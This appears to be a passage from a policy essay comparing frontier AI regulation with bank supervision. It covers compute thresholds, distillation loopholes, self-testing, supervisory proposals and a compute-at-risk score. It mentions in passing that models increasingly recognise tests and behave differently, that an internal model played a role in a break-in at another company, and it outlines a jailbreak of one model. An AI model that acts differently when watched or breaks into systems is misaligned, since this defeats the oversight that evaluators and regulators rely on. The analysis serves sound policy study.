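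### When shared faults coincide

Two AI models with the same flaw will fail together only if something triggers it in both at about the same time, as the fall in American house prices did for banks in 2008. Researchers create this condition by giving every model the same questions. In ordinary use, one company's model might misread a contract in March and another's might misread a similar one in June. Both companies would lose money, but the second could have learned from the first company's mistake.

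Similar errors are more dangerous when one event affects many systems at once, as when a sudden fall in share prices reaches every trading system within moments. The Financial Policy Committee worries that firms using advanced AI to trade could take similar positions and then react the same way under stress. This is still mostly a future risk, since autonomous AI trading did not appear to be widespread when the committee wrote.

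Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the danger depends less on how intelligent the AI systems are than on how varied they are and how tightly their actions are linked. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a theoretical model that Gong has only partly tested with data. Outside finance, a new kind of fraud or a change in tax law could expose the same flaw in many systems in the same week.

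Developers can repair a shared fault much faster than a bank can get rid of bad mortgages. A company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw a bad update and restore the old version for every customer, perhaps within hours. But the same arrangement lets it send a bad update to every customer at once, and withdrawing it does not undo the damage. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but millions of computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Developers also cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

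The variety of available models gives some protection. The Financial Policy Committee noted that widely available open-source models could make the market less concentrated. Leading models also differ in what they get wrong. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested three of them on 615 business questions. All three scored 70% or less on only 43 questions (7%). The best single model averaged 88.4%, and taking the best of the three answers to each question would have raised the average to 92.8%.

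To get that benefit, a customer would have to know which model to trust on each question. Chen tried several programs that chose a model for each question, and they captured almost none of the possible gain.

An outage is easier to protect against, because a customer can see that the model has stopped. A firm that has tested a second developer's model in advance can switch to it the same day. But if 10,000 firms switch on the same afternoon, the second developer may not have enough computing power to serve them all.

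## 2023 to 2026: how an AI system can sit in the wrong tier

A regulator who pays little attention to a model is unlikely to notice its faults, whether or not other models share them. The FSA supervised Northern Rock lightly because it had misjudged that one bank, and laws or developers can put a single AI model in the wrong tier in several of the same ways.

### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

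In October 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU chose 10^25 the following year. Neither figure marks a point at which models become dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research had specifically tied 10^26 to catastrophic risk. A 2024 Californian bill also used 10^26, and its supporters mostly saw the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

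Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued for using such figures anyway. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so they can do more harm if someone misuses them or if many people rely on them. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, and the company that supplies the computers can check the figure without seeing the model. Cutting computation to escape the rules would generally produce a weaker and therefore less dangerous model. Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to serve only as a first filter, to pick out the models worth examining. Tests of each model would then help decide which safeguards it needed.

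Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued the same year that the relationship between training compute and risk was unstable, and that more compute did not always mean more risk. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she also objected that thresholds ignored what people do with a model after training. Heim and Koessler thought she had overestimated what the thresholds were meant to do. That is a fair reply as long as the thresholds' errors are small. Bank supervisors used total assets as a similar filter, but total assets did not measure how many builders depended on the Australian insurer HIH.

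The filter's mistakes have probably grown since 2024. Even then, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run could raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. Fine-tuning, a main way of making such improvements, usually used about 1% as much compute as the main run, so including it barely changes the total. On those estimates, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold, might perform like one trained with between 10^25 and 4 × 10^25.

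Training compute soon appears to have ranked two OpenAI models in the wrong order. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) estimated that GPT-5 very likely took less computation to train than its predecessor, though it was better at coding and search. OpenAI had concentrated on newer kinds of post-training, which teach a model to reason through problems. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on initial training and $2 million on post-training could cut the first figure to $20 million and get the same performance. Both models were probably above the EU threshold, so the wrong ranking may not have changed anyone's duties. Small models are a better test, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think OpenAI's o3-mini was unlikely to have reached 10^26, yet it matched the full-size o1 model in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out.

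### Distillation and computation at the time of use

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated that distillation could reduce training compute by up to about nine-tenths. The invented model described earlier was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a student of similar ability might need only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's line.

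New York's original bill covered smaller models derived from large ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). But the final law defines a frontier model the same way California's does (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Both states count the computation a developer uses to modify a model it has already trained. A student is a new model, so it is not obvious that they would also count the computation used to train its teacher.

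A developer or user can also improve a finished model's results by using more computation each time it runs, for example by having it reason at greater length or produce many answers and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation at this stage could generally replace about 99% of the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then match one trained with 10^26, while staying below both the European and the American thresholds. Ansari found that none of the EU, British and federal American schemes attached duties to computation at the time of use. The laws in California and New York don't either. Banks' off-balance-sheet vehicles similarly moved risk to where capital ratios did not cover it.

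*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a 2025 paper, notes, however, that many techniques for using extra computation stop helping after a certain point. Someone who gave a model of GPT-4's ability 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it. The extra cost also recurs with every question, so the method suits a criminal with one valuable target better than a company serving millions of customers. The paper suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning.

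Thresholds also cover models that they perhaps should not. About 20 models were above 10^25 FLOP when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, and none was known to be above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would be above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Many of these will be old or unremarkable by then. LawAI, a legal research group, warned California that a threshold could cover harmless large models while missing dangerous small ones. That now looks like the most likely outcome if nobody updates the thresholds.

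### Capability jumps between tests

A correct classification can go out of date. RBS became a larger and weaker bank the day it completed its purchase of ABN AMRO, and a new version can change an AI model's abilities almost as suddenly.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Sceptics suspected that the model's abilities were exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known software flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

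The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

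Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen no jump. They had relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic released in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also too easy, and when two models both score near the maximum, a test cannot show that one is far better. A regulator relying on either kind of result would have put Mythos Preview in the same class as GPT-5.5.

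Forecasting the next jump is no easier. In November 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially beat the new estimate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Between annual reviews, capability would nearly triple at the first rate and rise almost sixfold at the second. The institute did not know whether the latest results were a new trend or a single jump.

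Anthropic noticed what Mythos Preview could do before releasing it widely, and the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirmed a significant improvement in simulated attacks. So frequent testing can work, provided someone tests the version people will use. SVB's supervisors took much longer to catch up with a bank that had tripled in size in two years.

### Developers that run their own tests

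Most of the evidence about a model's danger comes from the company that made it. In California and New York, large developers define the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks and assess their own models against them. They also choose the tests; Gluck notes that neither state's law requires a specific one. Under Basel II, a bank at least needed its supervisor's permission to use its own risk estimates and had to put them into an official formula.

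AI developers' incentives are more mixed than a bank's. A bank gained nothing from a high risk weight, but a developer may attract customers and investors by announcing that its model is alarmingly powerful. Outsiders could correct an error in either direction if they had enough access, and Epoch AI's study of Mythos Preview shows that they can do a lot with public results alone. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, which makes a low score weaker evidence of safety.

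Developers also count their own training compute, and reasonable people disagree about what to include. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a model's main training run, 1.5 × 10^24 on generating artificial training data and 1 × 10^24 on versions it discards. The main run alone is below the EU's threshold. Under the AI Act's preamble, the compute used to generate artificial data counts too, which brings the total to 9.5 × 10^24, still just below. If the discarded versions also count, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

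Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would include the discarded versions, because comparing them is part of developing the final model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended leaving them out. Casper and colleagues also want developers to produce itemised accounts that an auditor can check. Their example of a misleading figure is the reported development cost of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. That figure, less than $6 million, left out the cost of a more powerful model that had served as DeepSeek-V3's teacher.

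Heim and Koessler think the exact method matters little when the compute behind leading models grows about fourfold a year. They are right about frontier models, which will usually be far above the threshold by any method. The method matters more for a developer near the threshold that wants to stay below it.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models itself and restrict access to them (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about three for each of the dozen or so companies with published safety frameworks. That may be enough to examine a few models thoroughly each year, but hardly enough to repeat every developer's tests.

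### Models and firms outside the perimeter

The riskiest version of a model may be one that no customer can buy. Mehta points out that developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and that few rules apply to internal use. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI reported that a research model used only inside the company had "the broadest confirmed role" in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

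How far the AI Act covers such models is not settled. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because they have kept it in-house. Mehta accepts that some of the Act's duties apply during development, but thinks that tools a developer never intends to sell remain largely outside any formal regime. California's rules are clearer. Large developers must cover internal use in their safety frameworks and send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it. This is better oversight than AIG Financial Products had, since no regulator was examining its swaps closely. But a quarterly summary would probably arrive too late to help if a model broke into another company's systems over a weekend.

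Open-weight models, which anyone can download, create a different gap. The original developer can follow the rules while other people remove the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues would generally not make a company count the compute used to develop someone else's open model, because the records are often poor and everyone already has the model. They suggest that regulators may need a separate rule for a company that improves a very capable open model. California's vetoed 2024 bill included such a rule, which applied when fine-tuning a covered model cost a developer more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

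Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, no longer think it possible to keep powerful hacking abilities out of criminals' hands. That view may be too pessimistic about the next year or two. The startup AISLE found that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview, but recognising a flaw is easier than exploiting it, and Epoch AI found the large jump in exploitation.

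The American states also exempt frontier developers from most duties if their annual revenue is $500 million or less. California's bill originally set the threshold at $100 million, according to the California State Assembly. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a developer can afford to comply, but not to whether its model is dangerous. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost around $500 million. A new company that had raised a billion dollars from investors could afford that before selling anything, and it would still be exempt. SVB was also exempt from the stricter rules while it was taking the risks that led to its failure.

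Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the rules depend on the company instead of the model, for example on how much it spends each year on AI research and development. That would cover the startup, and it would cover everything a large developer does, including internal use, without a dispute over how to count one model's training. But it would still not cover a small firm that cheaply distilled or modified somebody else's model.

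### Has anyone designed around a threshold?

There is no documented case of a developer making a model smaller, or changing its training, to stay below a legal threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe ways to do it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan explain why firms might want to, but neither paper identifies a firm that has. Epoch AI attributed GPT-5's smaller training run to better returns from post-training and pressure from competitors, and did not cite regulation. DeepSeek's low figure made its model look cheap, which is good publicity even without a threshold.

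Developers have had little reason so far to avoid the stricter tier. The duties are fairly light compared with the value of a leading model, and the Commission could not fine anyone under the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. A company near the frontier would also lose more by falling behind its rivals than it would save on paperwork.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because nobody outside the companies has the data to look for avoidance properly. Researchers used detailed figures on individual banks, which regulators had been collecting for years, to show that banks shrank their derivatives at year-end. Many AI developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders cannot check whether models bunch just below 10^25 or 10^26. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson's rule about financial risk models: "Any statistical relationship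 will break down when used for policy purposes." AI is unlikely to be an exception if the duties become heavier.

### What regulators can already correct

Defenders of thresholds can answer much of this by pointing out that a crude threshold does little harm if it only decides which models get a closer look. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves. If crossing a threshold only means registering a model, wrongly including one creates some unnecessary paperwork. This answer doesn't cover models wrongly left below the threshold, which never get the closer look unless officials have another way to reach them.

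| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials move a single model below the line into the stricter tier? | Yes | No | No |
| Who can change the line? | The Commission | The legislature, on a state agency's advice | The legislature, though a state agency can make detailed rules |
| Can officials test models themselves? | Yes, since August 2026 | The law gives no such power | The law gives no such power |
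| Must large developers report on risks from internal use? | Probably, for models in the strict tier | Yes | Yes |

The EU can therefore correct the proxy error. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that distilling a model to get below 10^25 FLOP may not keep it out of the stricter tier, because the Act also allows classification by capability. But a dangerous model below the threshold is hard to find, because its developer does not have to notify the Commission. Officials would depend on their scientific panel, the press or their own testing to learn that it was dangerous.

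The Commission has been slow to update the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would free the Commission's small evaluation unit from unremarkable models. It would also leave more capable small models below the threshold, so it makes sense only if officials use their power to designate those models.

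California has less room to correct a mistake. Its legislators removed a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can recommend new definitions before 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them, and a developer can release several versions of a model before it does.

Repeated testing is the best available way to catch sudden jumps in capability, and developers already do a lot of it. The European rules come closest to ensuring that someone other than the developer can check the results. Neither testing nor the European rules help much with a capable model from a company with little revenue, or with an open model that strangers have modified, and these are the errors existing rules are least able to correct.

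## 2023 to 2026: which repairs would carry over to AI

After 2008, bank supervisors gained stronger powers to act early, tested every large bank against the same hypothetical recession, and added simple limits that did not rely on risk models. Several writers have proposed similar measures for frontier AI. Most of these would help officials learn more about each developer, and Mehta's scheme is also meant to find weaknesses that several developers share.

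### Continuous supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends that governments supervise frontier developers much as they supervise banks. A law would bar a company from certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless it accepted supervision. Officials could then read its internal documents, interview its staff and observe its meetings. At first they would mostly collect reports and share good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

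This would close some gaps in the current rules. California receives a summary of risks from internal use every three months, but a supervisor could ask about a new model the week its developer started using it. Wills also argues that many of the worst risks are still speculative, and that supervisors can watch for them without imposing rigid rules too early.

Because supervisors have a lot of discretion, the longer paper *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* supports using them only if no other kind of regulation could achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. That seems reasonable for the first, given how quickly compute thresholds have gone out of date. The banking record raises more doubt about the third. Washington Mutual's examiners had plenty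 of time and findings, but their agency still gave the bank a good rating.

Wills accepts that supervisors may become too deferential to an industry that knows more than they do and pays far better, but sees an advantage in letting companies earn lighter oversight by sharing information freely. The FSA offered banks the same arrangement, and its supervisors did little testing of their own at HBOS partly because the bank had been so "open and cooperative". An AI supervisor could instead reward openness with faster decisions, without reducing its own testing.

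Regulators can rotate supervisors so that nobody grows too close to one company. But the people supervising Northern Rock and HBOS changed so often that the FSA lost track of old problems. Comparing every developer on one subject may be a better protection against closeness, because an official who has just examined security at five companies will find it harder to excuse the weakest.

Passing good practices between developers would raise standards at the weakest companies, but if every developer adopted the same safeguards and tests, one new technique might defeat them all.

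The staff would be expensive but affordable. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the pay of a very good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisory team eventually reached 20 people. At that salary, a team of the same size for each of a dozen developers would cost about $240 million a year, roughly half of what Epoch AI estimated it cost to train Grok 4. Governments rarely pay such salaries, but they could fund them by charging the developers, as many bank supervisors charge banks.

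### Rules for the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose supervising any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. Regulators can approve a drug once, because it rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does after it leaves the factory, whereas a bank's products can suddenly become risky if its internal processes fail. They think AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

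Rules that apply to each model separately would miss dangers that do not come from any one model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine a capable model that lacks knowledge of pathogens with a weaker one that has it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to avoid arguments about what counts as a new model, so a covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and again before any decision likely to increase the risk substantially. They warn against a law that applies only after a developer finds a dangerous ability, because such a law would give developers a reason not to look.

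Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already have tests for companies under common control, and that there are so few large developers that a split would be obvious. The rule also counts planned spending, which improves on the thresholds that Silicon Valley Bank outgrew. A company that planned to increase its spending from $300 million to $3 billion would be covered at the start of the year, whereas the bank moved into a stricter category only after its average assets had passed the threshold.

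They admit they have no very good solution for dangerous models made by small companies. If such models spread widely, they expect that governments would need other measures, such as making infrastructure harder to attack. AIG also shows that putting the right company on the list does not ensure that anyone will examine its most dangerous business. AIG's supervisor had authority over the whole group but concentrated on protecting the small savings bank inside it.

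### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

American officials have already used broad discretion over a frontier developer without a supervisory system to guide them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

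Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

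That account comes from a company with a lot of money at stake. If it is right, though, the order did little for security, because an attacker could have used another developer's model. A supervisor who had already given several models the same task would have known this before sending the letter.

In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls were over (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department kept the power to reimpose the controls. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's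 request.

These terms amount to a small supervisory system, negotiated under pressure and with no basis in law. Anthropic also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are. That would have been useful in June, when the dispute was largely about whether one jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model.

Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Because of that history, outsiders could not easily tell whether security was the only motive for the June order. Mehta warns that a powerful AI regulator could punish companies that are out of political favour, and recommends court review, legal limits on how officials use the information they collect, and powers that expire unless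 legislators renew them. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

No such process existed in June. An executive order signed at the start of the month had created only a voluntary arrangement, under which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework and a bipartisan draft bill appeared in the same week.

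### An industry body under government supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Brokers must join and fund it, and the SEC supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for frontier AI. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for such a body, also under the SEC.

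Thomas, who had proposed such a body in April, argues that it could hire experts at market salaries and write rules faster than a government agency. It would cover any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 FLOP, and its government supervisor could add companies that had clearly organized their business to avoid the rules. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. If the body failed to write a rule the supervisor had asked for, the supervisor could write it.

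The body's staff would examine developers throughout training and use, and models would have to pass safety tests even for internal use. A borderline model might need extra tests, and a company that repeatedly broke the rules might face stricter monitoring. The government supervisor would handle the worst cases by imposing large fines or ordering a model's suspension.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to banks paying credit rating agencies to rate their securities before 2008. They would bar AI companies from funding the writing of safety standards but let them pay for shared testing tools. Thomas would instead fund the body with a charge on companies that sell computing power, so that it did not depend on any one developer. But the charge would still fall on some frontier developers, such as Google, that also sell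 computing power.

Other objections concern who should hold public power. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA enforces federal law without the properly appointed officers that the Constitution requires. Thomas would have the government supervisor approve every rule and hear appeals, but this answers only part of the objection because private staff would still carry out the examinations. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article on what finance can teach AI regulators, accepts a narrow role for bodies like FINRA but not as a substitute for public oversight. The Cato Institute (2026) views the approach more favorably and suggests that accredited evaluators could test frontier models against standards that independent technical bodies keep up to date.

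Google wants participation to start as voluntary and later become a condition of selling in the United States. The SEC's programme for investment banks was also voluntary, and its staff put little pressure on Bear Stearns. Starting with volunteers may be the quickest way to learn how to test models, but the law needs to set a date for making participation mandatory, or companies will have a strong incentive to postpone it.

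A body of this kind would be in a good position to notice when several developers' models failed the same test. But it could also lead every developer to train its models to pass one official set of tests, and the models might then all be weak at whatever those tests left out, much as banks all trusted the same credit ratings. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and propose certifying a company's processes and ongoing monitoring instead of a single test result.

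The plan is still unfinished. Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that the body's funding and the SEC's role were still unclear. The administration later circulated a draft executive order, but it then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

### Mehta's score for a single model

Mehta's scheme, published in July 2026, borrows more directly from banking. It would begin as a voluntary trial for the models developers use internally. Mehta starts by estimating how much damage a model could do if it turned against its developer's intentions:

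compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, on a scale where 1 is the most autonomous system seen so far in the industry. R is its reach, on a scale where 1 is the most widely used model. Mehta gives an example of a research agent that about 400 people use inside one company:

| | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
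| A | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| R | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Compute-at-risk | 3.15 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^25 |

The top tier in the example begins at 5 × 10^25. Mehta uses the cautious estimate, which puts the agent in that tier. The range for A was wide because the developer had disclosed only part of what the agent could do. Companies therefore have a reason to disclose more, whereas the FSA gave banks credit for seeming cooperative.

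The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, known as red-teaming. Each hour counts for less if the testers depend on the developer or have limited access:

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
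| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The example requires 1,000 hours for the top tier, so the developer is 412 hours short. Its own team would need another 1,373 hours to make up the difference, but the government institute could do it in 412 if it had full access. The weights are only placeholders, but they would give developers a good reason to grant outsiders access.

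The third measure is a robustness score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions. The agent scores 0.62, below the 0.75 required for the top tier. Because the agent falls short on both testing and robustness, the developer must restrict its network access, stop it from changing code that other systems use, and pay for an independent evaluation. In the meantime, the developer cannot give the agent more users or tools.

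Mehta would place extra requirements on developers whose failure would harm much of the industry, as regulators do with the most important banks. Requirements would also tighten when the whole industry was advancing quickly. The trigger would be an index based mainly on how fast the leading developers' total compute-at-risk is growing. Officials could depart from the index but would have to publicly explain why, much as bank regulators do with the credit-to-GDP gap.

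### Do the scores repeat the mistake of risk weights?

Mehta's score is better than a risk weight in one respect, because it includes a model's reach. If 10,000 firms depend on one model, its score goes up. The EU's classes of use make no such adjustment for minimal-risk products.

But the score does not depend on how similar a model is to other developers' models. Suppose ten developers each have an agent like the one in the example. Their cautious scores add up to 6.4 × 10^26 whether the ten agents have nothing in common or all learned the same flaw from the same data. Basel II's capital formula had the same limitation.

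Another problem is that the scales for autonomy and reach shift as the industry advances. If the most autonomous system became twice as autonomous, the example agent's cautious estimate for A would fall from 0.85 to 0.425. Its score would drop to 3.2 × 10^25 and it would leave the top tier, although it would be as dangerous as before. Mehta considers the moving scale appropriate, and it directs attention to the most advanced models. But it would also let officials get used to rising danger, as the credit-to-GDP trend did during the boom.

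The same feature weakens the index of how fast the industry is advancing. If every model doubled its reach in a year, every R and the total would stay the same. Mehta adds two faster signals to the index, progress on standard tests of AI agents and models crossing danger thresholds, but neither measures how many businesses depend on AI. Bank surcharges have the same defect, since they use each bank's share of a total. Mehta could fix the index fairly easily by measuring autonomy and reach against their levels in a fixed year and letting scores rise above 1.

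Multiplication also makes the score sensitive to a wrong guess about reach (R). Mehta sets a small minimum for R so that a powerful but isolated model does not count as harmless. But officials would have given a low R to the internal OpenAI model that later played a large part in the break-in at Hugging Face, because its developer did not intend it to reach other companies.

Developers would estimate many of these numbers themselves, as banks did with their risk weights. Mehta expects them to choose favourable figures, so the proposal borrows the idea of the output floor. Officials would publish standard tables for setting A and R, and developers would have to report the score those tables produce alongside their own. Comparing the two scores should reveal a developer that is much more optimistic than its rivals, but not an error in the tables.

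### What monitoring the whole industry would add

The more promising part of the scheme is the information that a central office would collect. Developers, outside researchers and government testers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and failed safeguards to it. The office would pass each report to a group of experts who already had a plan for that kind of problem. It would also record what developers had in common, including:

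- base models and training data
- cloud providers
- testing and agent software
- tools from outside suppliers
- staff who had moved between companies.

The office would send an alert if, for example, the same type of jailbreak worked on models from two developers within a set period. A developer that found the jailbreak on its own model would not know that others had the same problem, but the office would, and it could warn the rest of the industry before an attacker tried the jailbreak on their models.

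Alerts might be very common at first, since attacks often work on more than one model. Officials would need a way to decide which alerts mattered. Mehta also acknowledges that regulators took decades to build the reporting systems that measure connections between banks, and that nobody yet has equivalent figures for AI. Even a simple list of shared suppliers would be an improvement, and officials could compile one without agreeing on how to measure autonomy.

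Governments have adopted only some of these repairs. Mehta finds that the EU's tier for general-purpose models is the closest thing to the list of important banks, and that Britain, the United States and the EU all have technical staff who can test models. No government has requirements that tighten when the whole industry speeds up. Plans for withdrawing a dangerous model are only partial, and Mehta thinks they became weaker when Anthropic dropped its earlier promises to pause.

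### Stress tests, backstops and stages of intervention

A stress test for AI could ask every developer and its largest customers to prepare for the same event, such as three days without a widely used model. Suppose 5,000 firms rely on developer A, and in an emergency 3,000 of them plan to switch to developer B and 2,000 to developer C. If B has room for only 1,200 more firms and C for 800, the other 3,000 will have no service. An examiner might still approve every plan, since each looks sensible on its own, and officials would find the shortfall only by adding the plans together.

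The Fable 5 shutdown was a real event of roughly this kind. Customers lost the model within hours and did not get it back until 1 July, though Anthropic's other models kept working. Mehta proposes exercises that would measure how quickly developers and officials respond to events such as an attempted theft or a sudden advance at several companies. The AI Act and the three American state laws require nothing similar. They require developers to assess their own risks, but without a common scenario or a combined result.

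A backstop for AI would have to work even if everyone had misjudged a model. The EU's compute threshold does this in part, because it applies whatever the developer's tests show, unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. A limit on how fast developers can release updates would also be a backstop. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers in the 78 minutes before the company withdrew it. If the company had sent the update to 5% of those computers first and waited two hours, about 425,000 would have crashed.

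When an update repairs a security flaw, releasing it slowly leaves some users exposed for longer, so a rule would need an exception for emergencies. Slow releases would also do little to stop deliberate misuse, since one person with access may be enough to make a weapon. The AI Act and the state laws do not set such a limit.

Bank supervisors also decide in advance what they may do as a firm gets closer to failing. A version for AI developers might look like this:

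| Stage | Supervisors' judgement | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Testing and security look sound | Routine reports and visits |
| 2 | Weak testing, security or governance | Set a deadline for repairs |
| 3 | A model could cause severe harm unless the developer acts | Delay its release, limit internal use, order outside tests |
| 4 | Severe harm could happen soon | Withdraw the model from some or all users |
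| 5 | The developer has lost control of a model | Shut it down and secure every copy |

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went almost directly from the first stage to the fourth over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. With published stages, officials would have had to say which one applied and why, and Anthropic could have challenged their decision. Wills and Thomas both describe penalties that escalate in steps. The European Commission can inspect models, impose fines and restrict access, but the AI Act does not tie those powers to stages. The audits Illinois will require could give officials early warning of a Stage 2 problem, but the state has no power to move a developer to Stage 3.

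Stages would not help if supervisors wrongly trusted a developer's controls, as they did at HBOS. They also leave little time if a model's abilities double in a few months. A bank can spend a year in Stage 2, but an AI developer might release several new models in that time.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

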